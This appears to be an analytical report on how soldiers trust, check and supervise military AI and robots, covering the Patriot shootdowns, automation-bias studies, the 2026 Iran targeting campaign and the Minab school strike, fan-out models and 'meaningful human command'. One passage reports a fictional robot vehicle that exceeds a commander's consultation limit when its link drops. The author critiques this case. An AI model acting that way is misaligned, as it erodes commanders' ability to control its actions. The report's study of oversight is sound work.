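US Army researchers have found that it is hard to write a questionnaire that measures soldiers' trust in AI. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote their own questions because existing trust scales were based mostly on civilians, or on young service members with little experience of operations. Some questions asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire. The researchers then checked which answers tended to vary together and found four groups. One group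 included positively worded questions about trust whose answers ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust".

The live-fire event was better designed to test calibration. The researchers split 18 soldiers into three groups and gave each group a drone with a different level of success, which could show whether trust follows performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

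### Why most alerts can be false

A soldier who knows how accurate a machine is may still not know how far to trust a particular alert, because that also depends on how common real targets are. Consider a detector that flags 95 percent of targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It scans 10,000 objects, of which 2 percent are targets. It therefore flags 190 of the 200 targets and 490 of the 9,800 other objects, and the share of its alerts that are right is

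190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 0.28

How much a soldier should trust this detector depends on whether it has flagged an object. A soldier who hears that it is "95 percent accurate" and acts on every alert will be wrong 72 percent of the time. The same soldier can rely on the detector when it doesn't flag an object, because only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged objects are targets.

Training can teach soldiers the wrong level of trust. To keep everyone busy, an exercise planner might make 20 percent of the objects targets. In that exercise, 83 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct, and soldiers who learned to trust it there would trust it far too much on a battlefield where targets are rare.

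A human check can remove many of the detector's false alarms if the human's errors are independent of the detector's. A soldier as accurate as the detector who independently checked all 680 alerts would confirm about 180 targets and 25 false alarms, so 88 percent of the confirmed alerts would be right. But a soldier who looks at the same misleading picture as the detector may remove hardly any false alarms.

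### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles faced an extreme form of the base-rate problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the campaign had involved nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false alarms as correct ones. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

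The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the Tornado's flight path met criteria that were too broad. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their display with the wider air picture. They believed the missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

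According to the ministry, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army taught crews not to wait, because waiting would be the wrong choice against a real anti-radiation missile.

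On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the unit readied its launchers without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the electronic identification system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, stress the board's finding that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's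 assumptions stopped holding. They add that Patriot was a mature system with one narrow job and decades of testing, unlike the language models that the Pentagon now wants to field within 30 days of release.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames the shootdowns on uncritical trust in the automation and on training that drilled routines without building the expertise to recognise when the machine was wrong. People are poor at watching a system for hours and then stepping in during the one minute when they are needed. Hawley argues that a crew without the skill and time to understand what the system is doing does not control it, even if procedure gives that crew the final decision.

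Crews can also fail by disregarding correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Telling crews to trust their machines less, which would have been good advice for the Patriot batteries, would have been wrong for the *Vincennes*.

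### What experiments on automation bias have found

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

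People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' answers also depended on how hard the task was and whether the experimenters had described the adviser as highly competent.

This curve suggests that a short introductory course could make things worse by moving soldiers from wariness to overconfidence and no further. The experiment does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew about AI and did not assign some of them to learn more. The more knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways.

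Soldiers may also behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making and in AI specifically can reduce the risk of automation bias.

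That is encouraging for armies, but people at a selective academy may differ from the public in more than their training, and an experiment cannot put them in fear of an incoming missile. The content of the training also matters. The Patriot crews had plenty of military training, but part of it taught them to trust the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* also accepts that flawed use of AI can result from decisions high up in an organisation, even when the operator has no automation bias. For example, a commander who halves the time for review may let more errors through even if every reviewer is sceptical. The paper suggests studying this with teams in a laboratory, which would be closer to how a headquarters works than testing people one at a time.

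### Do explanations help?

Ryseff rejects DARPA's case for explainable AI because, he says, experiments have repeatedly shown that explanations make people more likely to defer to the AI without making the team more accurate. He gives two reasons. The first is that people assume others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI system shows none of the usual human signs. The second is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to find the right one. People who already know how to find the right answer don't need the explanation, while others can conclude from it only that the AI has worked hard on the problem.

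Research on civilians gives him considerable support. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and teams given explanations did no better than teams shown only how confident the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations had no significant effect across their 2024 collection of experiments.

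But Ryseff's argument leaves out problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied such a problem with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. A large maze takes effort to solve, but a person can quickly see whether a proposed route runs through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving. They helped little when the maze was easy or the explanation took a lot of work to follow. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews other studies and similarly concludes that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

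These results suggest that armies should choose explanations by how easily a soldier can check them. A paragraph on why a building is probably a headquarters may only make the recommendation more persuasive. Showing the newest photograph with its date gives the soldier something to inspect. The civilian experiments used reviews, exam questions and mazes, so evaluators still need to test whether soldiers under time pressure look at the photograph.

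### Can a machine be too reliable?

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, disputes that a better machine would solve the problem of soldiers accepting too much bad advice, even though it would give less of it. He draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Frequent failures keep users alert, but when failures are rare, users spend their time watching a display, their attention drifts and they lose the skills they would need to take over.

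A better machine produces a worse team only if the users' checking deteriorates faster than the machine improves. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 100 recommendations wrong and alert users catch 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. A better machine gets 4 wrong, but if its less attentive users catch 1, 3 get through. If they caught 2, the teams would be level. Testers could vary the rate of planted errors to find out whether attention falls that far with a given system.

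Pfaff accepts reliability as a sensible standard for software that classifies vehicles, since someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. His larger objection concerns software that generates plans or predicts what an enemy will do. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data. Because nobody can score such advice as right or wrong, nobody can calculate a rate of over-reliance on it.

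For those tasks he would ask how well the people, software and procedures together fit their environment. Commanders would check whether this combined system presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations of events, and revises them in response to feedback. They would repeat the assessment in each decision cycle and look for drift.

These are good questions for a staff to ask, but Pfaff sets no threshold at which a system would fail. He compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only have to help it catch enough prey to survive. That standard may suit a planning aid whose bad suggestions a staff can discard. It is a poor standard for choosing targets, because success against one target does not make up for killing the wrong people at another.

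Much of the public discussion of trust around the US Air Force in 2026 has been about how to increase it. At a conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, a directed-energy weapons maker, said that operators need to trust a counter-drone system when they have only seconds to respond. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that Hiatt expects humans to begin in the loop and end up outside it. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Under-reliance is a real problem, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that soldiers will bypass systems they do not trust. But if a programme measured its success by rising trust, Soldier A would count as a success despite accepting four-fifths of the machine's bad advice.

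### Checking at the pace of the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows how little time people may have to check a machine's output. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data inputs and moves possible targets through a shared workflow. Kane and Chaudhry report that the command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, while O'Connor gives the same total for the first month. Project Maven says targeting has since accelerated to 5,000 targets in a single day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

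The time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that either 20 or 5 teams work around the clock, each team reviews one target at a time, and each target gets one review. Twenty teams would have 28,800 minutes a day in total, and five would have 7,200.

| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target, 20 teams | Time per target, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
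| Campaign average (13,000 in 38 days) | 342 | 84 minutes | 21 minutes |
| First day | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Project Maven's claimed pace | 5,000 | 6 minutes | 86 seconds |
| Officials' goal (1,000 an hour, all day) | 24,000 | 72 seconds | 18 seconds |

The real times could be longer or shorter. Staffs can review targets before a war begins, and several strikes may hit the same target. But each review covers several jobs. Kane and Chaudhry note that US doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

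Speeding up targeting does not necessarily weaken human review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven replaced work in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, a change he calls "revolutionary" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). If the software removes only clerical work, reviewers could have more time to examine each target. Whether they get that time depends on whether commanders use it for checking or for striking more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

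The last public figures on Maven's accuracy suggest that human review could improve it considerably. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures predate the Iran campaign, and the Pentagon has little capacity of its own to update them. They also measure only object identification, not the share of strikes that hit the wrong place.

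Kane and Chaudhry compare the campaign with +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 percent, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person can approve a target in a second, but properly checking it takes time and independent evidence.

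Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told a Senate committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". His statement and the witnesses' warning can both be true. Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in reaching those decisions.

### The Minab school strike

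On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times; other counts differ somewhat. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

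Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose accounts appeared in September 2026. They said that military intelligence still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That report is difficult to reconcile with the commercial images, which already showed a school by the time the satellite image was taken. If either account is right, nobody acted on up-to-date information about the site.

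The officials also said that staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and that the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the personnel expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

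The officials also pointed to human failures. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. The Los Angeles Times adds that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

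None of this shows that an AI system chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the reporting places AI inside a human targeting process, working from an incorrect record. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August before the officials' accounts appeared, judged that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. The officials later also cited over-reliance by staff, but they spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not published the investigation that could confirm their accounts.

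The military has said little publicly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians". Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that a Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was continuing, although officials familiar with it described it as all but complete. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

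United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that applies whether or not the attacker uses AI.

If the officials are right, the check failed because people and software relied on the same record. Reviewers who compared the target on the screen with the database would have found that the two agreed, so they could not have prevented the strike unless they looked at something else, such as a recent image. Some of them also thought the software was checking the data, while its maker regarded that as the government's job. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with that work says it has already caught some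 anomalies. The function could also deepen the reliance that the officials described if reviewers start to assume that unflagged targets are sound.

Evaluators who plant errors to test human reviewers should therefore put some of them in the underlying records, where the software will repeat them. They should also vary the time allowed, to find the pace at which reviewers stop catching the errors. In war nobody plants errors, so a force can learn its rate of over-reliance only by finding out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He said militaries that don't assess the effects of their strikes cannot tell whether their AI tools are making things better or worse.

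## Can a small crew direct many machines under fire?

Checking each machine takes time, so an operator with several must divide their attention among them. Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate how many machines one operator can control, a quantity they call fan-out.

The estimate needs two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back above that level, including the time to work out what is wrong and decide what to do. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate this with a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. While it drives, the operator can help other robots, so

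machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the neglect time is 4 minutes and the interaction time is 1 minute, the operator can help four other robots while the first one runs alone, for a total of five. If combat halves the neglect time to 2 minutes and doubles the interaction time to 2 minutes, the total falls to two.

Combat could plausibly shorten the time a robot can work unattended (neglect time) and lengthen the time an operator needs to instruct it (interaction time). Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time depends on the task as well as the robot. The same robot stops sooner where obstacles are denser, and rough ground, sensor errors and other moving vehicles make its task harder. Neglect time also depends on the operator, because people who distrust a robot step in before it needs help. Interaction time grows when the operator has more to take in before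 giving an instruction.

A manufacturer can increase neglect time without helping the operator. For example, a robot that drives at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle. A robot that takes orders in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could use up all the time saved. A planner who hears that a vehicle can drive alone for an hour should therefore ask how fast it was going, over what ground, and how long the operator took to give it the task.

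### Machines that have to wait

The formula assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify two reasons why it may not. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. Or the operator may not have noticed that the vehicle needs help, which is a failure of situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They add this waiting time to the formula:

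machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Operators also do worse when they have no spare time. Five robots that each need one minute of attention in every five would keep their operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The table applies each correction separately to the earlier example, using an illustrative average wait of one minute.

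| | Calm | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Machines, original formula | 5 | 2 |
| Machines, with a one-minute wait | 3 | 1.7 |
| Machines, with the operator busy at most 70% of the time | 3 | 1 |

With either correction, the combat operator can run only one machine properly. That would still improve on the US Army's first robotics platoon, which uses two soldiers per armed vehicle, but it is far from one soldier directing many.

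When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in a simulation of identical, independent drones, the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing a problem. More automation helped in part, but even when operators stepped in only for exceptions, capacity was 36 percent lower than in the model without waiting. Operators can lose track through boredom as well as overload, and may then take minutes to notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of what a given person will manage.

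*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) explains another part of the shortfall by separating how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. Suppose a robot can run for four minutes but a nervous operator returns to it after two. If each interaction takes one minute, that operator has time for three robots instead of five. An overconfident operator who returns after eight minutes leaves the robot idle for four. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. In the paper's own model, the real number falls further below the robots' potential as the operator's estimate gets worse. Poorly calibrated trust therefore reduces the number of robots a crew can direct, as well as letting errors through.

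The number of machines one person can control varies too much between studies for an army to adopt a figure from any one of them. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which used simulated robots, performance on the search task levelled off at about eight robots. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles, depending partly on how autonomous the machines were.

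An army can measure how many machines its crews can direct by adding machines until performance stops improving. This gives a realistic answer but takes many trials. A quicker method is to give operators more machines than they can use and count at intervals how many are working acceptably. But if the area is too crowded for all the machines, the count will reflect the crowding rather than the operators' limit.

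Operators might escape these limits by commanding a group with one instruction. The older models cannot represent this because they assume a person deals with one robot at a time, as *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) points out. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force research system in which an operator calls a "play", as a sports coach does. Software then assigns vehicles to the play and reassigns them as conditions change, and the operator can alter any part of the play at any time. One interaction can thus serve several vehicles, but a play that goes wrong may leave several needing attention at once, which is when queues form.

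### What more autonomy costs the operator

Designers can also shorten interaction time by letting the machine make more of each decision. Rebensky and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested how far this should go. Participants supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes, then chose the route with no enemies. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found, and the experimenters varied who classified each target as friendly, enemy or neutral:

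- **Manual:** the participant classified every target.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a classification and the participant entered one.
- **Consent:** the drone filled in the classification and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone classified and confirmed the target itself, and the participant could review it afterwards.

Each of the 41 people in the analysis flew a five-minute mission at every level. In each mission the drones missed two targets and, except at the manual level, mislabelled two others. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about the mental and physical demands of a task.

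| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better accuracy and lower workload than the other two levels, and did not differ significantly from each other. Advice saved almost no effort, because people still had to look at each picture and enter an answer. But Rebensky and colleagues found that under veto, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and spotted the fewest targets the drones had missed. The numbers of wrong routes are too small to rank the four levels.

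The fan-out formula would give the highest number of machines per operator for veto control, because it requires the least interaction. But an operator can see that a robot stopped at a tree needs help, while a drone that has labelled an enemy as a friend carries on as normal. A programme could raise its number of machines per operator by letting crews check less. It should therefore report, with every span-of-control figure, the share of planted errors that crews corrected.

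The experiment always used four drones, so it does not show how many a person could supervise. More than half the participants had never used a drone, and they typically spent about ten minutes on the training slides. The researchers removed six people as outliers because of their trust ratings or the number of pictures they took by hand. These six may have been the people who relied on the drones far too much or too little, and an army would want to know about them.

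Talking with a machine also takes up attention. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory study, 32 people recruited through a university watched a simulated road while a robot searched a building. They reported the people and vehicles they saw, and answered the robot's questions about whether it had understood what they were seeing. For 15 of them, the exchange ended with their answer (the "directive" style), while for the other 17, the robot then replied that it agreed or disagreed ("nondirective"). Everyone did the task twice, once with something new appearing about every ten seconds and once every five.

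The faster pace did more harm than either style of conversation. Participants in the nondirective group correctly identified 88.2 percent of dangerous people at the slower pace and 77.0 percent at the faster one, and their average time to identify them rose from 4 to 6 seconds. The directive group took no longer at the faster pace. Wright and colleagues give two sets of accuracy figures for that group, a fall from 92.8 to 86.1 percent and a fall from 90.4 to 81.3 percent. The second set matches the average for all 32 participants, so it is probably mislabelled. False reports of obstacles roughly quadrupled in both groups.

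The comparison between styles is weak because the groups were small and many of the differences were not statistically significant. Still, questionnaires may miss some of the workload. Eye tracking suggested that the nondirective group was working harder, but its members did not report a higher overall workload than the others. The researchers suspect that the robot's feedback made people feel more competent. A crew that likes a talkative machine may not realise how much attention it takes.

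### What severe stress does to an operator

Participants in these experiments sat at desks and faced no consequences if they failed. Field studies of soldiers in intense training give a better idea of an operator's condition after days of fighting. In *The "Fog of War"*, Lieberman and colleagues (2005) gave the same computer tests to US Army Rangers and to trainees for the Navy SEALs during exercises designed to simulate combat stress. Every mental function they tested got much worse, including reaction time, vigilance, memory and logical reasoning. The declines were larger than those alcohol intoxication typically causes. The Rangers were officers with an average of nine years' service, so experience did not protect them.

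*Accuracy of Eyewitness Memory for Persons Encountered During Exposure to Highly Intense Stress* (Morgan et al., 2004) reports a study of 509 service members at a military survival school. Each was interrogated twice in a mock prison camp, and one of the interrogations included physical confrontation. A day after their release, some viewed a live line-up. They had spent about 40 minutes face to face with each interrogator, but they picked out the one from the milder session 62 percent of the time and the one from the violent session only 30 percent of the time.

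Supervising machines requires all of these functions. An operator needs vigilance to notice that a robot has stopped, memory to keep track of each robot's location and last order, and reasoning to work out a new instruction. In the fan-out formula, poor vigilance lengthens the waiting time, while slow reasoning and forgotten orders lengthen the interaction time. Neither study asked anyone to supervise a robot, so their figures cannot be used directly in the formula. Exercises that deprive people of sleep and exhaust them also cannot separate the effects of fear and fatigue. Lieberman and colleagues thought real combat would probably be worse.

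An army could come closer to combat conditions by measuring neglect and interaction times on the last day of a long exercise as well as the first. Designers can also reduce how much operators have to remember, for example by showing each machine's last order and when it was given. That would help a tired operator more than a rested one, so the benefit could be underestimated in a trial with rested crews.

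### When the link fails

Jamming cuts the crew off from the machine. They no longer know where the machine is, what it can see or whether it is damaged, and they cannot send it new orders. Olsen and Goodrich treat a communications delay as equivalent to neglect, so a jammed robot is in effect neglected until the link returns.

Suppose an enemy jams the link to the five robots for 20 minutes. Each can run alone for four minutes, so it does at most four minutes of useful work and then waits for at least 16. When the link returns, all five need help at once. If each takes one minute to help, the last robot waits another four minutes. At the combat rate of two minutes each, it waits another eight. A crew that already has as many machines as it can handle when the link is working has no spare time to clear this backlog.

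A remotely driven robot's neglect time, meaning how long it can work without an operator's attention, is close to zero, which makes it harder for a small crew to direct many of them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that remote control is still the predominant military use of robots. For example, in December 2024 the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian brigade's account of an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, that used dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. Soldiers operated the ground robots remotely, so the attack still needed operators and working links. One attack from 2024 cannot show how much autonomy Ukrainian ground robots have gained since.

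An enemy may also feed a machine false information. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) quotes a Chinese electronic warfare strategy to "hide the real and inject the false". When a machine loses contact with its crew, the people most likely to notice the deception are cut off from it. For uncrewed wingmen that jam and deceive enemy radars, the paper recommends stationing specialists close to the front, where they can update the aircraft directly without depending on vulnerable datalinks. That would help between flights, but an aircraft in the air and out of contact has only its existing instructions.

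### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues argue that armed forces should stop trying to keep machines under continuous control. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a widely used standard for autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system by a person who can intervene in what it does. They trace the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who based her version on the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

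They make three arguments against continuous control. It depends on constant, high-capacity links, which an enemy can jam. It also slows the machine to a pace its supervisor can follow. And armies already assign responsibility through command, without expecting an officer to watch every action a subordinate takes. Their proposal could also widen the span of control, since a machine given a mission could delegate parts of it to other machines.

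In a fictional example, a commander under attack has an unconscious soldier who needs surgery, and air evacuation is too dangerous. A robotic vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly concealed one. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

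The story shows the idea clearly but is not evidence that it works, because its writers decided how well the vehicle would understand the order. They nevertheless use it to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines, changing the answer for acting on commander's intent from "Yes and No" to "Yes". They also acknowledge that researchers have "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" a machine's understanding in this kind of teamwork, although the whole proposal depends on it. Without a way to measure that understanding, a commander cannot know whether a machine has grasped the purpose of a mission or only its wording.

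In the fallen tree case, the commander set a limit beyond which the vehicle had to consult, and the vehicle went past it because it could not reach the commander. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. But under such a rule, a machine gains freedom whenever it loses contact, so an enemy could loosen the commander's limits by jamming the link. Commanders could prevent this by stating in every order which limits still hold when the link is down. A vehicle carrying a casualty might be free to take any safe detour, while an armed one might have to hold its fire.

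Supporters of human control may also hold a view that is easier to defend than a demand for continuous control. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control need not mean steering a machine. Hayhurst and colleagues keep the standard for uncrewed wingmen and set three conditions for it: people must understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions. Their idea of control also includes limits on when, where and against what a weapon may act, which a commander can set before launch. Both papers want firm limits in advance, but they differ over how much a person must be able to examine once the mission is under way.

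The answer should depend on the job, because a bad detour might delay a casualty's care by critical minutes, while an attack on the wrong target is irreversible. Hepworth and colleagues chose an unarmed evacuation as their example, yet they recommend command for every military use of AI, including autonomous weapons. Evaluators could test how far command should extend by cutting the link at unannounced moments during exercises and recording what the machine does. Afterwards they would show the commander the same situations, but not the machine's choices, and ask what it should have done. If the commander's answers differ from the machine's choices more often the longer the link is down, the results would show how long a machine can safely act on its last order.

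## Can a hidden human stand in for an AI that has not been built?

Before a machine is built, an army can study how soldiers might work with it by putting a person in its place. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces some or all of the behaviour that participants believe comes from a machine. The participants' mistakes, workload and decisions about when to rely on the supposed machine are real.

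*Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) traces the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal used a person to simulate a self-service airline ticket kiosk. Kelley named it in 1983, while testing a calendar program that people could operate in ordinary language, after the man in L. Frank Baum's novel who works a fearsome wizard from behind a screen. Most later studies also simulated speech or text, because language software was often the part that worked least well. Language models can now handle much of that conversation, so a military trial today may need the hidden person more for unproven abilities, such as recognising that an order no longer makes sense.

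### Designing a trial

Suppose an army plans to give each infantry section a robotic vehicle that watches a road, reports each passing vehicle as friendly or hostile, and answers the section leader's typed questions. The experimenters first choose one assumption to test and decide what result would refute it. Here, the assumption is that leaders will reject at least 80 percent of the machine's wrong reports before anyone acts on them, and no more than 5 percent of the right ones. Without the 5 percent limit, a leader who rejected every report would pass.

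Next, the designers specify what the future machine will sense, do and get wrong. Tests of its camera software might suggest that it will misidentify 10 percent of vehicles, mostly at dusk or behind trees, and take 12 seconds to answer a question. It will have no information about which friendly units are nearby unless someone provides it. If the designers cannot write this specification, the operator will fill the gaps with common sense, and the trial will show only how soldiers work with a helpful human colleague.

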